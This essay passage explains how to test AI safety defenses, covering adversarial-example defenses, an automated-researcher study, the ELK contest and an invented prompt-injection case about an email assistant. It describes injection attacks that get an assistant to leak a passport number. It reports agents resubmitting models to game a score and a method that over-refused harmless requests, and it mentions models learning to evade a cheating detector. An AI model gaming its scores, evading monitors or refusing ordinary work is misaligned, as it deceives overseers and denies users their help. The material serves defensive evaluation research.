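The standard for calling a defense successful is also low. In the 2019 talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini compared machine learning with cryptography. If an attacker should have a 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of breaking a cipher, cryptographers call the cipher broken when that chance doubles. In machine learning, a defense can count as good even when half of all attacks succeed.

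Most proposed defenses have probably never been seriously retested in public. Carlini and colleagues used software to search 612,495 research papers from the past ten years and found 1,652 that might describe defenses against adversarial examples, including many false matches. They narrowed these to 211 clearly different defenses with public code, but could get only 46 to run. Most of the rest needed outdated software or lacked instructions. Those defenses may work, but few people will take the trouble to test them. By comparison, researchers had shown just over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective.

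### Thirty ideas on their first try

A study from Anthropic's fellowship program, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), tested proposed fixes without first selecting those that seemed to work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked 28 safety researchers for ways to train a model out of a particular kind of bad behavior. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of work in technical AI safety, and each had published on at least one of the behaviors in the study. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven behaviors. Another expert reviewed each idea before the team accepted it.

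Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and used it to train a small model three times. The researchers could not revise an idea after seeing the results.

Three to five benchmarks measured each behavior. On each one, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. An idea that closed 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 17%. If the third benchmark didn't improve, the score would be zero. An idea also scored zero if it clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

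On only four of the seven behaviors did any human idea pass this capability check with a score above zero.

| Behavior | Human ideas | Any above zero? | Best automated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | Yes | 82% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | Yes | 67% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | Yes | 26% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | Yes | 79% |
| Reward hacking | 5 | No | 96% |
| Social bias | 4 | No | 60% |
| Power seeking | 1 | No | 41% |

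*Human ideas, and the share of the safety gap that the best automated method closed. Source: Chen and colleagues.*

At least ten of the 30 ideas therefore scored zero. A zero does not show that an idea was bad, because a lack of progress on one benchmark could cancel real progress on the others, and ideas often need adjustment before they work. The only idea for power seeking improved safety but failed the capability check. Results also varied widely among ideas for the same behavior. On deception, the six human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, according to Anthropic, but the best came fairly close to the best automated method.

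### Sixteen hundred automated attempts

The automated methods came from agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each behavior for up to 48 hours, sharing a leaderboard and a review of earlier research. In each round, an agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the trained model.

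The agents produced 1,601 methods for ten behaviors. On all seven behaviors that also had human ideas, the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from each result and the best of about 150 scores is partly luck.

Agents that started from one of the human ideas ended up with scores similar to those of agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches of each kind. Testing and revision may have mattered more than the starting point. But the agents could drop the human idea if something else worked better, so the result doesn't show how well each idea could have done if they had kept developing it.

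The best human idea and the best automated method for reducing deception were nearly the same. A small model may correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but give a different answer when a user offers a tip for hearing what they want to hear. Both methods trained the model to give the same answer with and without this kind of pressure, using its own honest answers as examples.

More complicated methods were not clearly better. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate each method's complexity from 1 to 100, where a single standard training step rated at most 15. Complexity and scores were correlated because both rose during each search, but among methods from the same stage, the correlation was weaker or reversed. Larger training sets did not generally produce better scores either.

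Adding the right component could still make a large difference. In one test on sycophancy, agents limited to ordinary fine-tuning on examples closed at most 4.5% of the gap. Agents that could also train the model to match its own answers from a better prompt or setting closed 18.7%, and agents with no restrictions closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single search.

Methods developed on one benchmark often helped little on others. When agents worked on a single prompt injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap there but only 2.0% on a second benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third. In a larger jailbreak test with 453 scored methods, the winning methods also brought almost no average improvement on benchmarks the agents had not worked on. When agents developed methods on several benchmarks, the leading method for each of the ten behaviors also improved results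 on a benchmark they had never seen.

### A small recipe for a large model

The agents mostly worked on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. To try the approach on a much more capable model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial safety training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally uses.

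In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best had about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets, and it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Published training recipes for open models have used far more, such as roughly 300,000 pairs of answers for one model and over 1.4 million human comparisons for another.

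This result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of the safety training, because the score came from the same automated audit that Sonnet 5 had used to choose the examples. The score also covered only ten kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning, which can produce new bad behavior.

The capability check in the main experiments was also weak, because it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten reported methods reduced the models' ability to follow detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, yet all ten passed the check. Chen and colleagues add that stronger human researchers with more time might have had better ideas. They also warn that the approach cannot find fixes for failures that nobody can yet measure, and that some failures may appear only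 when a model works for days.

### A prize for ideas without a counterexample

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, held a contest in early 2022 on *eliciting latent knowledge*, its term for the problem of getting a model to report its internal information truthfully. In the standard example, an AI predicts what a camera pointed at a diamond will show. Developers train a second program, the *reporter*, to answer questions about the diamond using the AI's internal information.

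The reporter could learn to describe what is really happening, or to predict what a person watching the video would believe. Both strategies give the same answers whenever people judge correctly. They differ when people are fooled, for example if a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, and that is when an honest answer matters most.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for an idea that handled every counterexample already published, even if it did not solve the whole problem. The top prize of $50,000 was for a new idea that was especially promising or that took another new idea to break.

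*ELK prize results* reports that the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. About 16% of the proposals won a prize, and none won the top prize. In the first round, the center evaluated 30 proposals and paid $70,000 to eight people, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

An idea could win a prize without surviving. The center gives a counterexample or serious objection to each of the main families of proposals, which cover about 90% of the entries. One prizewinning idea was to penalize a reporter if its answers change suddenly while the situation changes gradually. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. A reporter that imitates human beliefs would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe", while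 an honest one would give almost the same answer.

The counterexample is an AI that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that can reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

Another approach rewarded the reporter if its answers helped a second AI, but the reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. Some entrants removed that choice. The center replied that the reporter could still hide a code in claims about things nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon.

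A proposal to compress the AI's internal information before the reporter sees it held up somewhat better. The center described a way the proposal could fail, but was not sure that a computer could do what that failure would require.

These failures differ from a broken image defense because the center looked for any imaginable situation in which a method would fail, and said such situations might never occur in practice. Nobody tested the proposals by training models with them. The contest therefore shows how hard it is to find an idea with no known counterexample, but not how often the ideas would work. More people proposed similar ideas than the center expected, so the 197 entries were not 197 independent attempts.

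### Why weak tests persist

Carlini gives three reasons why weak tests have remained common, besides the difficulty of the work itself.

Designers have little to gain from breaking their own defenses. If they spend six months on a defense and then find a successful attack, they have a negative result, which conferences rarely publish. Good tests also take time, which is hard to set aside when success makes the paper hard to publish. Carlini doesn't accuse researchers of testing badly on purpose.

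There are also too few expert reviewers. Around 2020, three leading conferences each received between 50 and 100 proposed defenses. If a conference received 75 and each had only a 5% chance of getting no expert reviewer, about four would be accepted or rejected without one, and some weak papers would get through by luck.

Carlini wrote that reviewers seemed to require high accuracy under every threat model before accepting a defense, and that they rejected good papers with narrower claims. This encourages researchers to claim more than they can support, which helps explain why so many defenses failed by their own standards.

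Nasr and colleagues say that tests of language model defenses were worse than tests of image model defenses had been a decade earlier. Automated attacks on text are slow and unreliable, and large-scale testing by people is expensive, so many researchers reuse old collections of attacks.

The latent knowledge contest rewarded people differently. Entrants could win money for a new counterexample, including one that defeated their own proposal.

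### Can AI systems do the testing?

Automated testing could reduce the shortage of skilled attackers. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each one had to fit a particular defense. Language model agents can now do part of the work of fitting an attack to a defense.

In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could break published defenses for neural networks. They gave agents a paper describing a defense and the code for it, and asked for images that would fool the protected network. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 defenses that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of 51 implementations from real research projects. The agent that did best on the research implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Giving an agent the published attack on a defense did not help much.

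Those models are old, and stronger ones would probably do better. In 2026 a fully automated attack found universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers. But Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful automated attack in their benchmark is not conclusive evidence against the original defense, because they may have run some defenses in simplified form or with poor settings.

Chen and colleagues used Petri, another kind of automated testing tool. One language model invents situations meant to bring out a certain behavior and talks with the model under test, and then a language model grades the result. This is harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions, but weaker than a fully adaptive attack, because the instructions describe the bad behavior and not the fix the test should try to defeat.

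The audits suggested that the last part of a search may achieve little. On deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two behaviors, so they treat this as an open question.

Automated researchers can also exploit the tests. The monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, though none of these became a reported result. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In a separate week-long search on a larger model, the method with the highest safety score got 48, compared with 22 for the best accepted method. Chen and colleagues rejected it because it had made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

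## How should a simple idea be tested before it is believed or dismissed?

Passing a test is good evidence for an idea only if a bad idea would probably have failed it. Most of the defenses in the failure counts had passed the tests their designers chose.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 proposed defenses really work. This and the other figures in the example are illustrative. A static test passes 95% of the sound defenses and 80% of the unsound ones, because nobody wrote its attacks with these defenses in mind. That leaves 95 sound defenses and 720 unsound ones, so the chance that a defense that passed is sound is

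95 / (95 + 720) = 12%

Suppose 100 of 1,000 defenses are sound, so the chance that any one of them is sound is 10% before testing. Skilled outsiders who know how each defense works then attack all 1,000. If 90% of the sound defenses and 5% of the unsound ones survive, 90 sound and 45 unsound defenses remain, and the chance that a surviving defense is sound is 67%. The other 10 sound defenses fail because of bugs in the code or mistakes in scoring.

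| Evidence | Sound defenses left | Unsound defenses left | Chance that a defense is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Passed a static test | 95 | 720 | 12% |
| Survived a strong adaptive attack | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Passed both | 85.5 | 36 | 70% |
| Survived a weak adaptive attack | 90 | 450 | 17% |

*Illustrative figures for 1,000 defenses. The fourth row assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. In the last row, half of the unsound defenses survive.*

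The result depends on how often the attackers can break an unsound defense, so calling an attack adaptive is not enough, as the last row shows. It also depends on how many defenses work in the first place. If only one in 100 did, surviving the strong attack would raise the chance that a defense works to just 15%.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared static and adaptive tests of real defenses. With one small language model, the best static attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. With another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defenses that looked strongest in the static test let through up to half of the adaptive attacks.

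### Six steps, and one invented proposal

A newcomer with a simple idea can test it in this order:

1. State the claim and the threat model.
2. Name the source of difficulty: fixed data, an attacker who adapts, or a model whose behavior shifts in response to the fix.
3. Try to break the idea.
4. Compare it with the plainest alternative.
5. Add a control that should not work.
6. Invite outsiders to attack it.

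Suppose the newcomer wants to protect an email assistant from prompt injection. A second model would summarize each incoming message, and the assistant would read only the summary, which is meant to leave out any hidden commands. The proposal and its results are invented.

The claim "summaries stop prompt injection" is too vague to test. The newcomer instead writes that an outsider who can email the user and knows the summarizer's instructions will get the assistant to leak private data in fewer than 5% of attempts. The assistant should also complete at least 95% as many ordinary tasks as before.

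It helps to write down in advance what each result would mean. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for defenses that check an assistant's actions, such as CaMeL. If they still work against a strong attacker who knows their rules, that would mean they are a real advance, while failure would mean researchers are repeating an old mistake. The protocol also counts how often a defense asks the user for approval, since a defense could look very safe by asking about everything.

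A static test is only a first check, because the attacker can adapt. Such a test would be enough if the newcomer only wanted the assistant to cope with long, badly formatted messages.

The newcomer tries 200 stock injections, which succeed 60% of the time against the unprotected assistant and 4% of the time against the summaries. Many designers would stop here. In their 2019 guide to testing defenses, Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool" and advise designers to try as hard as they can to show that the defense doesn't work.

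Holding out some of the stock injections for a final check wouldn't help much because, as Carlini said in his 2019 talk, a held-out set is not an adaptive attack. The newcomer instead reasons that a summary keeps whatever looks important, and disguises the command as the main point of the message. For example, an email says that the visa office needs the user's passport number sent to a certain address by Friday. A faithful summary includes the request, and the attack works 30% of the time.

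The newcomer also reads the successful attacks by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, to make sure they didn't just exploit a flaw in the scoring. Nasr and colleagues warn against giving the attacker too little computing power. They consider a defense insecure if an attacker can break it in a day with a cluster of ordinary graphics chips.

The simplest alternative is to have ordinary software make the assistant ask the user before it sends anything to a new address. With this rule, each kind of attack succeeds 2% of the time. The assistant completes 78 of 100 ordinary tasks, compared with 80 without protection and 71 with summaries, which tend to leave out details such as booking codes.

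Ordinary code also did best in a real comparison. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups against an attacking program that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A coded filter that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The task suited a filter because the developer had planted the secrets and knew what to look for. The result is weaker evidence that filters can stop harmful content that takes many forms.

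As a control, the newcomer now has the second model copy each message word for word instead of summarizing it. A copy keeps every command, so it should not protect the assistant. But stock injections succeed only 15% of the time when the assistant reads the copies, so 45 of the 56 percentage points gained in the first test were not due to summarizing. Perhaps the copying removed odd characters that the stock injections relied on. Studies of inoculation prompting used irrelevant prompts as the same kind of control.

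The attack needs a control too. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on an undefended model and on a deliberately broken one. If the attack fails on those models, its failure against the defense is not evidence that the defense works.

The newcomer publishes the code and the exact models, with a single command that runs the whole defense. This makes outside testing much more likely, because testers don't have to rebuild the defense first. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined the ICLR 2018 defenses, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking the rebuilt versions. Within days, an outsider finds a message that makes the summarizer write the attacker's command into the summary, and the attack success rate reaches 45%.

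Both parts of the original claim are false, since the assistant also completes only 89% as many tasks as before. Summaries do stop most stock injections, but the plain rule does this better. The newcomer should still record exactly what failed, because someone may find a better use for the idea, as happened when randomized smoothing made noise training useful.

### What a checklist can catch

Carlini and colleagues also provide a checklist for defenses of image classifiers. Many of the items test whether the attack is working properly:

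- An attack with many steps should do better than an attack with one.
- Allowing larger changes to the picture should never make the attack less successful.
- With no limit on the changes, the attack should succeed every time.
- An attacker who can see the network's weights should do at least as well as one who can't.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If it does, the attack stopped too early.

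Testers should count a picture as safe only if every attack failed on it, rather than average the results of different attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half of the test pictures. Its average accuracy is 50%, which is also its true accuracy under attack if both attacks fool it on the same half. But if they fool it on opposite halves, its true accuracy is zero, because an attacker can use whichever attack works on a given picture.

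Carlini and colleagues call the list "neither necessary nor sufficient". A defense could satisfy every item and still be useless. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the strongest defenses at the time, even though it did not satisfy every item.

Researchers relied too heavily on a similar list. Athalye and colleagues described five common signs of obfuscated gradients, such as one-step attacks beating longer ones, and warned that the signs might not cover every case. Later researchers still treated a defense that showed none of the signs as free of obfuscated gradients.

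In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which showed none of the five signs. This method adds random noise inside a network, learns how strong the noise should be, and trains the network on attacks. Popovic and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet categories, with an attacker who could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255.

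| Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Under a ten-step attack | Under the same attack with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacks only | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| With added noise | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

*Results for one version of Parametric Noise Injection. The network without noise has nothing to average. Source: Popovic and colleagues.*

The noise seemed to add almost ten points of robustness, but the noisy network did worse than the one without noise when the attack averaged the gradient over 25 random draws at each step. This happened in all 16 such comparisons, across two types of network. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding the averaged attack to the checklist, but warn that the longer checklist may still miss cases.

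A checklist records mistakes that people have already made. Once designers know the list, they fix those particular problems before publishing, so more unsound defenses pass. Passing is then weaker evidence that a defense is sound, though failing an item is still a useful warning.

### Looking for counterexamples on paper

Some proposals concern AI systems that nobody has built yet or could safely test. Researchers can still examine these proposals with the *builder-breaker* method, in which one side proposes a plan and the other looks for a situation where it would fail. One person can play both parts.

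*My research methodology*, an essay on this approach, gives an example. The builder proposes an AI that predicts what cameras would show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks the plan with the best rating. The breaker replies that an AI that understands the world better than the raters might find a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and makes them show something pleasant but false. The essay treats a plausible story of failure as reason enough to look for a better proposal, without claiming that the failure will happen.

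The breaker's claims need checking as much as the builder's, because a story of failure can also be wrong. In another of the essay's examples, the objection relied on an AI that predicts the world by simulating it in fine physical detail, including the computer that runs the simulation. Such a simulation is impossible, so the objection failed as first stated, though a less extreme version survived.

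*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes the method as a cooperative game in which the builder and breaker guard against both accepting a bad plan and rejecting a good one. The builder may answer that a counterexample is unlikely, but has to state the assumption that makes it so. The essay also suggests counting how many assumptions can fail before the case for safety fails. If three arguments each rely on a different pair of three assumptions, any one assumption can fail and one argument will still hold.

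A commenter on that essay objects that the method leads researchers to treat speculative dangers as certain and to design ever stranger plans around them. For example, if developers reward an AI for approaching a diamond, the breaker says the AI may learn to care about the reward process instead of the diamond. The commenter would rather find out which training conditions lead to each outcome. The essay's author replies that the builder is free to make this argument.

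When today's models make an experiment possible, it is a better test of an idea than a counterexample on paper. The AI researchers that Chen and colleagues used cost roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for the human ones. When a test is that cheap, a counterexample is a good reason to run it rather than skip it. The Alignment Research Center likewise cautioned in *ELK prize results* that failing to win a prize did not consistently indicate a proposal's value.

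### Advice to newcomers, and the opposite mistake

Arbital's *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem* addresses people with a single idea for making advanced AI safe. It advises them to read about the known difficulties, work on one part of the problem, and state their idea clearly enough that someone could show today if it is wrong. It also suggests starting by looking for flaws in existing proposals, such as utility indifference. Most proposals fail, so a critic who believes a proposal is flawed is more likely to be right than an inventor who believes their own will work.

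A commenter called the page condescending and questioned its main advice, arguing that the accepted list of subproblems may be wrong and that a good approach may not fit it. The commenter imagined a community that worries about robots hitting people, offending them or stealing, and that would tell someone with a deeper theory to start by preventing injuries. The page's author accepted much of the complaint about tone and agreed that a broad idea is fine if its supporters defend it in detail.

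The request for a clear statement holds up better against this criticism than the request to think small. The email proposal was modest, but nobody could test it until the newcomer put a number on it.

johnswentworth (2022), in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of training an AI to help align AI. Others suggest training on human feedback, or fixing problems until they go away. By the same rough estimate, which rests on limited data, most newcomers take about five years to reach something plausibly useful. Actively looking for flaws in their own plans can shorten this.

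In the discussion of the essay, the researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the most common suggestions are whole research topics rather than bad ideas. Another reader worried that people reject ideas because they might fail, when every available idea might fail. johnswentworth answered that a plan that can't survive surprises will fail in a new field, and that one counterexample usually represents many similar ones. A third reader pointed out that the standard objection may itself be wrong, and that newcomers who learn to accept it will never find out.

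Some of these "bad ideas" have since proved useful. Human feedback made language models much more helpful, and AI agents have found training methods that reduce several kinds of bad behavior. Neither result shows that the idea would work for a far more capable system, which is the problem johnswentworth had in mind. But anyone who dismissed the ideas for that reason would have missed their current uses.

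Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of proposed solutions to alignment, does not think that the right one has to be complicated. He draws a comparison with ReLU, a rule for the output of each unit in a neural network:

max(x, 0)

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Most earlier networks used a more complicated function, the sigmoid, whose slope is never more than 0.25. Over ten layers, those slopes alone shrink the gradient to less than a millionth of its size, while ReLU's slope of 1 for positive inputs leaves it intact. The simpler function worked much better, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it.

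Yudkowsky suggests that a textbook from a hundred years in the future might contain ideas for making AI safe that are as simple as ReLU. He worries that people won't find them in time. Researchers could compare ReLU with the sigmoid by training networks with both, and a bad network did no harm. But he expects the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI to be fatal, leaving no chance to try again.

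Critics reply that experts may be biased toward seeing problems as hard. One argued that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, pays people to work on a hard problem, which gives them a reason not to notice an easy answer. A defender replied that the institute looks for solutions that are simple in the way general relativity is simple, and that any bias would be against easy solutions.

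Such bias could explain why experts overlook a good idea, but it can't show that a particular objection is wrong, and inventors have their own reasons to overlook flaws. A more useful suggestion from the same discussion is that anyone who rejects a simple idea should describe a precise failure, ideally a small program in which the idea visibly goes wrong; Arbital asks the same of newcomers.

### When a partial fix is worth using

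A fix that falls short of its original claim may still do more good than harm. Suppose the email assistant handles 10,000 tasks a month, and 20 of them contain a planted command. At the rate in the invented results, about 12 of those attacks would succeed without protection.

| Protection | Successful attacks | Extra failed tasks | Failed tasks per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, stock attacks | 0.8 | 900 | about 80 |
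| Summaries, best adapted attack | 9 | 900 | 300 |
| Asking before sending to a new address | 0.4 | 200 | about 17 |

*Monthly figures for the invented email assistant.*

If attackers adapt, summaries are worth using only if one leak does more harm than 300 failed tasks. Carlini and colleagues likewise argue that any loss of ordinary accuracy in an image classifier may be too much if attacks are rare and mistakes do little harm. Once the plain rule is in place, adding summaries could prevent at most 0.4 attacks a month, so they would probably not be worth the extra failures even if they worked perfectly.

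These calculations leave out how people respond to the fix. A developer who trusts the summaries might give the assistant access to the user's bank account, and each successful attack would then do far more damage. A partial fix is safer when the developer keeps the other safeguards and limits what the system can do in case the fix fails.

A model trained with a partial fix can also learn to get around it, as models did when they were penalized for cheating that an imperfect detector caught. If a second detector, kept out of training, finds as much cheating as before, the penalty has only made the cheating harder for the first detector to catch.
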